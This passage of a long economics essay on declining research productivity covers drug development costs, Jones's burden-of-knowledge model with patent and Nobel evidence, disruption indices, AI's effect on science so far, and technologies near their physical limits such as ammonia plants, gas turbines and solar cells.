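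A more serious problem with the trial counts is that the keyword search Bloom and colleagues used also counted articles that only discuss trials, such as literature reviews, and the number of these multiplied. In *Medical Research as a Productivity Indicator*, Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) trained a language model to recognise reports of drug trials, with error rates below 5%. They found about 150,000 published between 2010 and 2022, and the yearly number barely changed. The number of other medical papers nearly doubled, largely because of publications from China, while several measures of their average quality fell.

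Durvasula and colleagues conclude that the data since 2010 don't support a decline in medical research productivity. Their trial count overlaps with Bloom and colleagues' heart disease series for only two years and doesn't overlap with the cancer series. It makes the trial figures in the table doubtful but can't be used to correct them. Even if the number of trials is steady, spending can rise because each trial can become more expensive.

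### Why each drug came to cost more

Scannell argues that a good explanation must explain why the fall was both very large and gradual. The proposed causes fit the general explanations of falling research productivity as follows.

| Proposed cause | Kind of explanation | Would AI researchers avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap older drugs are hard to beat | Fishing out and weak markets | No |
| Regulators and ethics rules demand more | Institutions | No |
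| Laboratory tests predict poorly what will help patients | Search cost, but not one of learning | Only with better tests |
| Companies fund costlier projects | Markets | No |
| Researchers have used up the easy targets | Exhaustion | No |

Scannell gives most weight to competition from cheap older drugs. When a patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies, often for around 10% of the original price. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. A new drug has to improve on the best existing one enough to justify a much higher price. As in Kortum's model, success therefore becomes rarer even without a ceiling.

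Companies have responded by moving to diseases where research had mostly failed. Nearly all antibiotics date from before 1970, and nearly all antidepressants from before the early 1990s, while advanced Alzheimer's disease and many cancers remain hard to treat. The easier drugs may already have been found, but existing drugs also reduce the reward for developing new ones. A chemist might have a good idea for a new antibiotic that no company will fund.

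Stricter rules probably contributed as well. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as experimental material, and Scannell thinks this may have been extremely productive, though it would horrify people today. But a single tightening would have lowered productivity only once, so stricter rules could explain sixty years of decline only if regulators kept tightening them.

Among the causes of the decline, poor laboratory tests are the one AI might do most to fix. Before testing a drug in people, researchers test it in animals, cells or computer simulations, which they call disease models. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks drugs in nearly the same order as trials in patients would. Scannell argues that high predictive validity usually matters more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many drugs.

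A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the true benefits of possible drugs follow a bell curve, and a model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with those benefits. If researchers test 10,000 drugs and pick the one with the highest score, its expected benefit is 1.9 standard deviations above average. Testing a million drugs raises this to 2.4. Testing 10,000 with a model whose correlation is 0.7 raises it to 2.7, so a moderately better model helps more than testing a hundred times as many drugs.

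Good disease models also tend to fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure correctly identified drugs that worked in people, and those drugs became cheap generics that discouraged further research. Models that predict poorly can stay in use for decades because they never lead to a cure that would make them unnecessary.

Cheaper laboratory work didn't stop the decline in new drugs per billion dollars of research spending. Between 1950 and 2010, gene sequencing, automated drug testing and computational chemistry spread through the industry, and some of their costs fell by orders of magnitude. If the cost of searching through molecules had been the main obstacle, drugs per billion dollars should have risen. The decline might have been even steeper without these tools, but they didn't remove its cause.

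The decline could also reflect companies rationally paying for costlier ideas that patients increasingly want, and *Endogenous productivity of demand-induced R&D* finds evidence consistent with this. If insurers will pay more for cancer drugs, a company can afford projects with worse odds, and measured research productivity falls even though science has not become harder. Scannell also thinks the incentives are skewed, because a company can patent a compound, but rivals can copy the insight from a better disease model. As of 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, chosen using models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

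The literal version of the exhaustion argument, that researchers are running out of compounds or drug targets to try, has the least support. The number of possible chemical compounds is practically infinite, and Scannell cites several studies that found plenty of unused drug targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on. However, many of these targets may have little to do with any disease, which makes their number weaker evidence than it seems.

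### The recovery since 2010

The FDA approved an average of 47 new drugs a year between 2016 and 2025, according to its *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). The average was about 46 in the first half of that decade and 47 in the second, so approvals stopped growing after their initial rise, and any increase in research effort since 2016 must have lowered research productivity again. The year 2026 may be an exception. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 approvals by 9 October, as many as in all of 2025, and Laafon counts 57 by 24 November, two short of the 2018 record.

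Ringel and colleagues (2020) found that the number of patients eligible for each new drug fell as approvals rose. Companies had turned toward rare diseases, and half of the drugs the FDA approved in 2025 were officially designated as treatments for diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. If approvals double while the typical drug suits half as many people, new drugs reach no more patients than before.

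Easier approval explains only a little of the recovery. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts an early sign that a drug is likely to work, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. Nine of the 57 approvals in 2026 used this procedure. The other 48 are still about twice as many as the FDA typically approved in a whole year before 2010.

Genetic evidence is a more convincing explanation. When a fault in a single gene causes a disease, researchers know which process has gone wrong, can find patients who share the fault, and can reproduce it in laboratory models. These models therefore predict relatively well how patients will respond to a drug. Genetic evidence has helped much less with common diseases, in which many genes and circumstances each play a small part.

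Research productivity roughly doubled between 2007 and 2014. An existing stock of usable targets would not explain that increase, so something must have made more targets usable. Of the 46 drugs approved in 2025, 20 worked in a way that no existing treatment did. In August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug that blocks RAS, a family of proteins that drives many tumours. Researchers had known about RAS for decades but long thought it nearly impossible to block, and chemists needed new methods to make it a usable target.

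The recovery is therefore good evidence that targets as a whole are not running out, but weaker evidence that the long decline has ended. A twofold gain is small compared with a hundredfold fall, and diseases with a simple genetic cause may be another set of easy cases. If so, approvals could fall again once companies have developed treatments for most of them.

### Drugs found with AI

Companies test a drug for safety in phase 1 trials, look for signs that it works in phase 2, and confirm the benefit in larger phase 3 trials. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% had succeeded in phase 2, close to the usual rate, although very few molecules had reached that phase. These results suggest that AI is good at designing safe molecules with suitable drug properties, but they don't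 yet show that it is better at choosing molecules that treat disease.

Takeda reported in late 2025 that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists designed with extensive computer simulation, had succeeded in phase 3. Its target was already well known, so the computers mainly helped with the chemistry. Zasocitinib is not among the 57 drugs on Laafon's list. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease. In a phase 2 trial in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity over twelve weeks while those on a placebo lost some. But the trial had only 71 patients, too few to settle whether the drug works.

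Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on drug research in the near term. He argued that AI has made the most progress in chemistry, which rarely holds up drug development, and that a system can't learn to predict patients' responses from unreliable data. AI systems have improved greatly since he wrote, which casts more doubt on his forecast than on his reasons for it. A more capable system might extract more from poor data or suggest better experiments, but someone would still have to run them.

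### What depends on patients and time

Much of the remaining delay comes from waiting to see what happens to patients. Suppose 6% of people who have had a stroke have another within a year, and a new drug lowers this to 4.5%. A trial would need about 7,000 patients, each followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. Faster computers wouldn't shorten that year, but if AI found a drug that lowered the risk to 3%, about 1,500 patients would be enough.

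The FDA's own review is a smaller obstacle. A standard review takes about ten months after the application is filed, and a priority review takes about six. The FDA approved orforglipron, a pill for obesity, in about 50 days under a pilot programme. Even an instant decision would save less than a year on most drugs.

An invented example illustrates how much AI could raise research productivity in drug development. Suppose trials account for two-thirds of the cost of developing drugs, and one drug in ten that enters trials reaches the market. If AI made all the work before trials free, each new drug would cost a third less, so research productivity would rise 1.5-fold. If AI also picked only drugs that worked, companies would run a tenth as many trials for each new drug, and research productivity would rise 15-fold. The real gain would be smaller because companies usually stop trials of failing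 drugs early, so failures cost less than successes.

A fifteenfold gain would be large, but it would still leave productivity at about a seventh of its level before the hundredfold fall. Almost all of the gain would come from choosing the right drugs, and even an AI system that needs no years of training can't do that without better evidence about human disease. Reversing the rest of the fall would take cheaper trials, which would require either new drugs with much larger effects or regulators who accept earlier signs of benefit. Neither would make it easier to improve on a cheap generic that already works well.

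## Inventors and scientists who must learn more before they begin

Most of the obstacles that slowed drug research would slow any researcher, human or not. The burden of knowledge is an exception because it affects only researchers who are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited speed. Benjamin Jones points out that a machine passes easily from one owner to the next, but every new scientist has to learn the subject from the beginning.

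### Choosing how much to learn

In Jones's model, people choose between ordinary work and innovation at the start of their lives. An innovator then picks an area, such as aircraft or drugs, and decides how much of the knowledge behind it to learn. Jones pictures that knowledge as a circle, and each innovator learns an arc that covers a share b of it. The depth of knowledge, D, is the amount there is to learn at every point, so an innovator learns b × D in total, at a cost that rises with the amount:

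cost of education = (bD)^ε

Depth grows along with technology, in proportion to A^δ. The larger δ is, the more each advance adds to what newcomers must learn.

Innovators who know more of the circle have more facts and methods to combine, so ideas come to them more often, in proportion to b^m, where m measures how much breadth matters. Each innovator widens the arc until a little more learning would cost as much as the extra ideas would earn. Jones shows that innovators who choose this way always spend the same fraction of their lifetime income on education. Income rises in step with technology, so spending on education does too, and it buys an amount of knowledge proportional to A^(1/ε). Dividing by depth gives the share of the circle that each innovator covers:

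b is proportional to A^(1/ε − δ)

If δ is greater than 1/ε, every generation studies more than the last and still covers less of its field.

Suppose that ε is 1 and δ is 2. When technology doubles, innovators spend twice as much on education, but there is four times as much to learn, so each covers half as much of the circle. Carrying out an idea takes knowledge from the whole circle, so an inventor who covers half of it needs one partner, and one who covers a quarter needs three. If m is 0.5, the narrower inventor also has 29% fewer ideas. Teamwork has no drawbacks in the model, so the whole loss comes from inventors knowing less of their fields. In a fuller version, education also takes time, so a longer education leaves fewer years for research.

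The narrowing of expertise shows up in the growth equation as a lower φ:

measured φ = φ without the burden + m(1/ε − δ)

The last term is −0.5 in the example. If φ would otherwise be 0, an economist would measure a β of 1.5 instead of 1 and might conclude that easy discoveries were running out, even though they weren't. Jones accepts that economists can't distinguish the two explanations using economy-wide data, and he looked for evidence in the careers of individual inventors.

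### Inventors since 1975

Jones studied the 2.1 million patents the US patent office granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in each of 36 technical fields. To measure specialisation, he checked how often people who invented alone switched among the office's 414 technology classes from one patent to the next. They switched about 54% of the time, and this share fell by about 3 percentage points a decade.

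Patent records don't give inventors' ages, so Jones matched names and postcodes with a website of birth dates and found ages for about 56,000 inventors. Among those who obtained their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years a decade. The sample covers about 7.5% of American inventors and is unusual, because the records include postcodes only for inventors who had not yet signed over their patent rights, many of them independent. Jones reports that the trend hardly changes when he adjusts for the observable differences between these inventors and the rest.

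His comparison between fields is more surprising than the trends over time.

| Field | Average age at first patent | Inventors per patent |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 30.5 | 2.75 |
| Drugs | 29.9 | 2.91 |
| Nuclear technology and X-rays | 29.5 | 2.08 |
| Semiconductor devices | 29.3 | 2.25 |
| Amusement devices | 29.5 | 1.41 |
| Furniture and house fixtures | 29.1 | 1.42 |

Drug patents have twice as many inventors as patents on amusement devices, yet the inventors start at nearly the same age. The model predicts this pattern. Fewer people enter a field that is hard to learn, so those who do face less competition, until expected incomes are equal across fields. Because innovators spend a fixed fraction of their income on education, they also spend the same amount in every field. They therefore start at similar ages, but in harder fields each learns a smaller share of the field's knowledge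 and needs more collaborators.

Jones checked this by measuring depth directly, counting the patents that a patent cites, the patents that those cite, and so on. Where this count was already large, an increase of one standard deviation went with about one more inventor per patent. Solo inventors with deeper patents were less likely to change fields, but age at first patent differed by at most a tenth of a year.

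The similarity in ages is weaker evidence than it looks because the table includes only people who first patented between the ages of 23 and 33. A field whose inventors typically began at 36 would still show an average near 29. Jones found similar results with other age limits, but every limit leaves out late starters. The figures on team size don't have this problem and cover almost all the patents.

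### Great achievements at later ages

Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, looked for the same delay among the most successful researchers, using the ages at which Nobel Prize winners did their prizewinning work and inventors made the advances listed in almanacs of technology. The average age rose by five or six years over the twentieth century, or about eight after allowing for changes in the mix of fields and countries.

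Some of the rise reflects an older population, since a country with more 50-year-old scientists will have more 50-year-old prizewinners. Using census data for the Americans in his sample, Jones attributed about three of the eight years to the ageing population and five to changes in the typical career. He estimated that leading researchers became active at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000, and that their most productive age moved from about 30 to nearly 40. Older researchers did not become more productive to make up for the lost early years.

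Universities might demand longer degrees to sort job applicants, whether or not the research requires the extra knowledge. Jones shows that scientists whose training the world wars interrupted had to make up the lost time afterwards, and that fields and periods with later doctorates usually have later achievements. Both results would also follow if a doctorate were merely a requirement for entering research. The specialisation data are better evidence against the sorting explanation, because longer degrees alone give a solo inventor no reason to stop moving between technologies.

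Later starts probably explain little of the measured fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues count money spent on research, which mostly leaves out people still in full-time education. A scientist who works from 31 to 65 has a career a fifth shorter than one who starts at 23, but could achieve as much per working year. A delay lowers research productivity only if it uses up a person's most inventive years. If the burden of knowledge has a large effect, most of it would have to come from narrower expertise.

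### Soviet mathematics comes into the open

Team sizes could be rising for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as cheaper communication, costlier equipment or more generous naming of co-authors. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) used the collapse of the Soviet Union to test whether knowledge itself makes teams grow, in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* Soviet mathematicians led the world in parts of their subject, but their government restricted travel, foreign publication and access to foreign journals. When those restrictions ended around 1990, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had much more to learn.

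The shock was larger in partial differential equations and operator theory, where the Soviets had been especially strong, than in areas such as abstract harmonic analysis, where they had been weaker. Agrawal and colleagues compared papers from 1970 to 2010 in both groups of subfields, leaving out any with a Soviet author.

| Subfields | Authors per paper, 1970–1989 | Authors per paper, 1990–2010 | Increase |
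|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematicians strong | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet mathematicians weak | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew an estimated 8% more in subfields where the Soviets had been strong, after allowing for other differences between the subfields. The gap opened shortly after 1990, and authors in those subfields also cited more Soviet work and specialised more. Cheaper email or travel would have affected both groups of subfields, and pure mathematicians need little equipment, so these factors are unlikely to explain the gap.

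Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated at the same time, so competition for jobs might have pushed their new colleagues into teams. American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet work did become less productive. But Agrawal and colleagues found the same shift toward teams in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan. The published version of the study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), also reports the effect in other countries outside the United States.

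This is the best evidence that new knowledge makes teams grow, but that knowledge accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in team size in the subfields where the Soviets were strong. The rest could come from the ordinary accumulation of mathematical knowledge or from causes unrelated to knowledge. Growth in team size also doesn't prove that each member achieves less.

### Knowledge that newcomers can skip

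Progress sometimes reduces what people must learn. Astronomers before Copernicus needed years to master Ptolemy's system, in which planets moved on circles upon circles around the Earth. Nobody needs that system to calculate an orbit today. Tools also spare their users much learning, since a biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. In an early version of his model, Jones allowed for new ideas replacing or simplifying old ones, in which case δ is negative and the burden shrinks.

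Quantum mechanics may have given young physicists a way to contribute before they had mastered the old experiments. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2011), the share of prizewinning physics done by people under 30 or 40 rose while physicists were developing the theory, then declined for the rest of the century. In chemistry, achievement by young researchers declined more steadily. The theoretical share of great contributions to physics peaked in 1933, which is consistent with this explanation.

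Complete replacement seems to be rare, however. Students still learn Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate, and anyone who wants to replace a theory has to know it well enough to show where it fails. Jones adds that if there were less to learn, people who studied longer should know more of their field, but inventors have been starting later and specialising more.

### Keeping up with colleagues

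Researchers also have to learn what their contemporaries are finding. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to isolate the time this takes. Each researcher has a numbered level of knowledge and acts once per unit of time on average. In the faster version of the model, a researcher at the highest level innovates and moves up one level, while anyone below copies the leader. Every innovation leaves the rest of the community out of date, so most actions go into catching up.

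A community of N researchers advances approximately the square root of 2N/π levels per unit of time. A hundred researchers advance about 8 levels and ten thousand advance about 80, so each researcher in the larger community contributes a tenth as much, although every step is as easy as the first. This corresponds to λ = 0.5 in Jones's equation with duplication.

Nunn and colleagues suggest that this complicates Bloom and colleagues' argument. With a λ of 0.5, the 41-fold fall in American research productivity shrinks to about ninefold. That probably overstates the effect, because some of the extra researchers went into new fields, where they didn't have to keep up with the old ones.

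In the slower version, researchers don't know who is ahead and copy colleagues at random. Knowledge still grows without limit, but a community of any size advances by at most about 1.4 levels per unit of time, compared with 1 for a lone researcher who only innovates. Two researchers do best by spending about 5% of their time learning from each other, while members of a very large community do best at nearly 30%.

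### Whether papers have become less disruptive

If researchers are specializing more narrowly, their work might also change their fields less. Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 that the average paper and patent had become much less disruptive. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) reports that their measure fell by about 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and about 80% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

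The measure, called the CD index, treats a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the works it built on. Each later paper scores +1 if it cites only the paper in question, −1 if it cites both the paper and its sources, and 0 if it cites only the sources. The index is the average of these scores. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the sources, the index is 0.4.

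Some critics argue that flaws in the databases drive the decline. If a database is missing the reference list of the paper in the example, the eight later papers that cite it appear to cite none of its sources, and its index becomes 1. Older papers are more likely to have incomplete records. Suppose every paper has a true index of 0.02, and the share of papers without recorded references drops from 30% to 1%. The measured average then falls by about 90%, even though the true index has not changed. Longer reference lists could also lower the index, because an author who cites more works is more likely to cite a paper together with its sources.

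The invented example shows only that an artefact could be large enough to explain the fall. Whether it does depends on the true share of missing references. Sobkowicz lists five papers that dispute the index or how researchers use it. He also cites a 2026 reply by Wu and colleagues, not yet peer-reviewed, which collects other analyses that confirm the decline. Fort and colleagues identified breakthrough patents by their wording instead of their citations, and found that the number per research dollar rose over much of the same period. Both results can be true, because the average patent can become less disruptive while the number of important ones grows. Still, a 90% fall that depends on one index is weak support for any explanation of falling research productivity.

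The same caution applies to *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar index. The researchers measured how quickly 3 million scientists moved into new fields as they published more. Each time the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon doubled his number of papers, the number of fields he had worked in grew by about 65%, compared with 17% for a specialist physicist. Scientists in the most mobile quarter were more likely to write highly disruptive papers throughout their careers, and late in life they did so about as often as specialists did early on. These mobile scientists also published fewer papers a year, and they have become rarer in all ten disciplines studied.

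In Jones's model, too, breadth makes people more inventive and becomes less common over time. But Lin and colleagues found that papers drawing on more fields were less likely to be disruptive, so the advantage of mobile scientists doesn't seem to come from combining more knowledge. They attribute it to these scientists' habit of replacing what they learned in training. Scientists also tend to resemble their supervisors in how much they move, and hiring and funding favour specialists. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from customs that institutions could change, even if knowledge kept growing.

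### What AI has changed so far

If AI had already reduced how much researchers must learn, they would be starting earlier, working across more fields and needing fewer colleagues. Most of the available evidence measures publications instead. Hao and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. Yet the range of topics scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.63%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%, as AI-assisted work moved towards areas with plenty of data.

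The threefold difference doesn't measure AI's effect, because productive scientists with large groups may be the first to adopt new methods. Scientists were using AI well before chatbots became available in late 2022, so much of this work probably relied on machine learning to analyse data. This use of AI speeds up research but doesn't shorten anyone's education. The drop in the range of topics is small, but the hope was that AI would broaden what scientists can work on.

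Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied language models more directly, using 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Output per researcher rose by between 24% and 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. It rose most in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers, which suggests that AI removed a barrier to writing. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex prose, once a sign of a better paper, now tends to accompany weaker work.

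AI could add to the effort of keeping up that Nunn and colleagues describe, because more papers mean more to read. Papers also take longer to check. An audit of 2.5 million medical papers found one invented reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. AI can also summarise the extra papers, but readers who rely on summaries have to trust that the underlying work is sound.

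AI could lighten the burden more directly by teaching people faster. Jones thought better education might offset the growth of knowledge, although he expected physiology to limit how fast people can learn. In two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues (2025), students learning to program did no better on average with a language model than without one. Those who asked it for solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. The experiments covered only a few programming lessons, far less than a doctorate requires, but they provide no evidence yet that people are reaching the frontier of knowledge sooner.

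### A researcher with no training time

An AI system that does research itself would avoid the burden of learning more completely than a scientist who uses one, because its developer pays to train it only once, however many copies it runs. In Jones's model, nobody has a reason to specialise when education is almost free, so each copy would learn every field, work without partners and have more ideas than a narrow expert.

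The size of the resulting jump would show how much of the fall in research productivity the burden had caused. Bloom and colleagues' β for the American economy is 3.1. If narrowing expertise accounted for 1.5 of that, a figure chosen purely for illustration, an AI researcher that knew every field would be about six times as productive as today's human researchers, and its productivity would keep falling with a β of 1.6. If the burden explained all of β, the jump would be 41-fold and research productivity would then stay constant, while if it explained none, there would be no jump. As with the tests for a ceiling, the comparison has to use the amount of research work done, not its cost.

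Jones's comparison of fields also implies that the gain should be larger in fields with more to learn, such as biotechnology, than in fields like amusement devices. Patient trials would hide much of any gain in medicine, so a gain should be easier to see in a subject that needs no experiments, such as mathematics, where AI systems have begun to prove open results.

In Jones's model, people who learn the same area of knowledge partly duplicate each other's work, and a million copies of one AI system are an extreme case. Using systems from different companies may not add much variety. Song and colleagues (2025) found that the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. Copies that shared every result immediately would spend no time catching up, but they could still try the same ideas and miss the same ones. Research productivity could then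 jump when the first copies started work and fall as their number grew, even if most discoveries remained to be made.

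## Processes and devices close to their physical limits

Even an AI researcher that knew every field couldn't make a process do better than physics allows. For a few technologies, theory gives the limit directly, so engineers can calculate how far each new record is from it. These records can show whether gains shrank near the limit, as the bounded equation predicts, and what engineers worked on afterwards. They can't be used to measure research productivity because they don't include how many people worked on them.

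### Ammonia

Nearly all nitrogen fertiliser starts as ammonia. Factories make it with the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas. The process can't use much less energy than burning the ammonia would release, about 18.6 gigajoules per tonne. The International Energy Agency's *Ammonia Technology Roadmap* (2021) gives the same figure as the theoretical minimum for a plant running on pure methane, after subtracting the useful steam the plant produces.

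| Period | Energy used by new or best plants (gigajoules per tonne) | Efficiency as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | About 100 | 19% |
| Middle of the twentieth century | About 60 | 31% |
| Around 1970 | About 40 | 46% |
| 2007 | 28 | 66% |
| 2021 | 28 | 66% |

The early figures are uncertain. *The cost of ammonia production* (Nitrogen+Syngas, 2023) puts the first plants at over 200 gigajoules, twice the agency's figure. The 1970 figure is inferred from *Energy Efficiency and CO2 Emissions in Ammonia Production* (2009), by the fertiliser industry's association, IFA, which states that new plants used 30% less energy than those of forty years before. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, puts 1960s designs still above 60 gigajoules. Some of the disagreement may arise because the plants ran on different fuels, since even the best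 coal-based process uses about 42 gigajoules.

The sources agree much better on the recent record. The best designs reached 28 gigajoules by 2007 and have stayed there. At two-thirds of the limit, the bounded equation would add only about 2 to β, so progress should have slowed but not stopped. Either a ceiling below the thermodynamic one or a loss of interest in saving energy must explain why it stopped.

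Ammonia factories use more energy than the thermodynamic minimum partly because that minimum applies to a process that runs infinitely slowly. To make ammonia at a useful speed, factories need temperatures of 400–650°C and 100–400 times atmospheric pressure, and only part of the hydrogen reacts on each pass through the reactor. Nitrogen+Syngas calls 28–30 gigajoules per tonne close to a practical limit.

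The remaining saving is also worth less than it sounds. At a low gas price of $5 per million British thermal units, an efficient plant uses about $150–160 of gas per tonne of ammonia. A perfect plant would save a third of that, or about $50, on a product that sold for $500–550 a tonne in early 2023. At Europe's much higher gas prices, the saving would have been about $140. By comparison, an efficient plant emits about 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of ammonia, which would have cost roughly $190 at the European carbon price of the time.

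It therefore makes sense that research turned to cutting carbon emissions. One option is to get hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity, but wind and sunshine vary, while the Haber-Bosch process works best when it runs steadily and takes hours to days to start from cold. Cardiff University (2024) lists faster ramping up and down among the ways to cope with this, and describes electrocatalysis, a different route to ammonia, as still at an early stage. In *Clean ammonia production*, Noelker and Bagga (2023) present thyssenkrupp Uhde's design tool, which looks for the plant and energy storage with the lowest lifetime cost. They warn that too much flexibility can be an unnecessary expense.

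Most existing factories use far more energy than the best ones. The world average was about 41 gigajoules per tonne in 2020, so bringing every plant up to the best available standard would save an average of 13 gigajoules per tonne, more than the 9 that separate the best plants from the physical limit. Coal-based plants account for about a quarter of production, much of it in China, and replacing them takes money rather than new discoveries.

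### Gas-fired power stations

A combined-cycle power station burns gas in a turbine, then uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. The limit comes from Carnot's theorem of 1824:

maximum share of heat converted to work = 1 − (temperature of the surroundings ÷ temperature of the heat source)

Temperatures are in kelvin, which is measured from absolute zero. If the gas enters the turbine at 1,600°C (1,873 K), roughly the figure for the newest machines, and the surroundings are at 15°C (288 K), the efficiency limit is 85%.

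The design has a lower ceiling because the compressor delivers air at perhaps 450°C and the flame heats it from there, so not all the heat is added at 1,600°C. An otherwise perfect plant would convert about 76% of the heat into work.

| Plant | Date | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation of Siemens turbine | Before 2011 | 58.5% |
| Irsching, Germany | May 2011 | 60.75% |
| Düsseldorf, Germany | January 2016 | About 61.5% |
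| Bouchain, France | June 2016 | 62.22% |
| Keadby 2, England | May 2024 | 64.18% |

The first two figures come from *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) and the third from Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Düsseldorf power plant sets performance and efficiency world record*. The fourth comes from GE, which built the turbine at Bouchain, and the last from Modern Power Systems. The table leaves out the 63.08% that GE reports for a plant at Nishi-Nagoya, Japan, because that figure is gross efficiency, which doesn't subtract the electricity the plant itself uses.

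Keadby 2 is at 76% of the Carnot limit and 84% of the lower ceiling. Efficiency rose by about 0.29 percentage points a year between Irsching and Bouchain and by 0.25 a year between Bouchain and Keadby. The narrowing gap would produce a slowdown of about that size, but three records from rival manufacturers are too few to confirm it. GE says a 1% gain normally takes ten years of development, but the record has risen by one percentage point about every four years since 2011.

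In the thirteen years since Irsching, manufacturers have cut the fuel needed for each unit of electricity by 5%. They now also advertise how quickly their plants respond. Irsching could supply more than 500 megawatts within half an hour, and Keadby 2 can change its output quickly to complement wind and solar power. A station that runs mainly when the wind drops burns less gas in a year, so another percentage point of efficiency saves its owner less money.

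Raising the gas temperature by another 100°C would lift the Carnot limit only from 84.6% to 85.4%. Turbine blades already work in gas hotter than their melting point, and would melt without the cooling air that flows through them. The Carnot limit does not apply to fuel cells, which turn a fuel's chemical energy into electricity without first turning it into heat.

### Silicon solar cells

Sunlight consists of photons with different energies. A solar cell's material has a band gap, the least energy a photon needs to free an electron. Photons with less energy than the gap pass through. Photons with more energy than the gap free an electron, and the excess is lost as heat. A material with a small gap therefore absorbs many photons but gets little energy from each, while one with a large gap absorbs fewer photons but gets more energy from each.

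In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the best compromise. A cell with a single junction, meaning one light-absorbing layer with one band gap, can convert at most about 33.7% of the energy it receives from ordinary sunlight. Silicon's limit is lower, at about 29.4%, mainly because some freed electrons fall back and pass their energy to other electrons, which lose it as heat.

LONGi, a Chinese manufacturer, has set a series of silicon records, all certified by a German institute.

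| Date | Efficiency | Gap to the limit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 26.81% | 2.6 |
| April 2025 | 27.81% | 1.6 |
| January 2026 | 28.04% | 1.4 |
| September 2026 | 28.29% | 1.1 |

PV Tech reported the first, AAP's *LONGi EcoLife Series Module Top TaiyangNews Global Ranking* the second and LONGi (2026) the third. The latest is a LONGi HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency, reported in PV Tech's *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency*. Global Times' *28.29%! LONGi sets a new world record for crystalline silicon cell efficiency*, which reads like the company's own text, puts the cell at 96.2% of the theoretical limit. This implies a limit of about 29.4%.

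Efficiency rose by 0.41 points a year between the first two records and by 0.34 points a year between April 2025 and September 2026. In both periods, LONGi closed about a fifth of the remaining gap each year. The bounded equation predicts this pattern for steady research effort near a ceiling, where each year's gain is proportional to the remaining gap. LONGi's effort may not have been steady, and a company can choose when to announce a record, so the close fit is partly luck.

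Silicon solar cells are at 96% of their efficiency limit, and this closeness to the ceiling adds about 25 to silicon's β. Further research could raise the efficiency of a single silicon junction by at most 1.1 percentage points, which would give 4% more electricity from the same sunlight.

The efficiency lost in turning silicon cells into panels is larger than the gain still possible in the cells themselves. In April 2026, LONGi's best cell was 28.13% efficient, and its best module, a panel of connected cells behind glass, was 1.7 points lower at 26.4%. LONGi says it now mass-produces 700-watt modules with the new cells, and PV Tech reports that another Chinese company is converting existing factories to a related design.

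### Tandem cells

A tandem cell puts a second material with a larger band gap on top of the silicon. This material is usually a perovskite, one of a family of crystals that factories can deposit as thin films. It absorbs high-energy visible light and turns more of that energy into electricity than silicon would, because its band gap is closer to the photons' energy and less is lost as heat. Red and infrared light passes through to the silicon below.

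TaiyangNews' *35.5%! LONGi Once Again Breaks World Record for Crystalline Silicon-Perovskite Tandem Solar* gives 43% as the efficiency limit of a silicon-perovskite tandem. The 1961 calculation still holds for cells with one band gap, but the tandem has two. With unlimited layers, the limit in ordinary sunlight would be about 68%.

According to AAP, LONGi's tandem cells reached 31.8% efficiency in May 2023, 33.5% in June and 33.9% in November, passing the single-junction limit. The company announced 35.5% in July 2026. pv magazine's *JinkoSolar claims 35.24% efficiency for perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell* (2026) reports a slightly lower figure from a rival. Tandem records are already rising more slowly than in 2023. LONGi's rose by 2.1 points between May and November 2023 and by 1.6 points in the following two years and eight months. The 35.5% cell is at 83% of the limit for tandem cells,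 so output could still rise by about a fifth.

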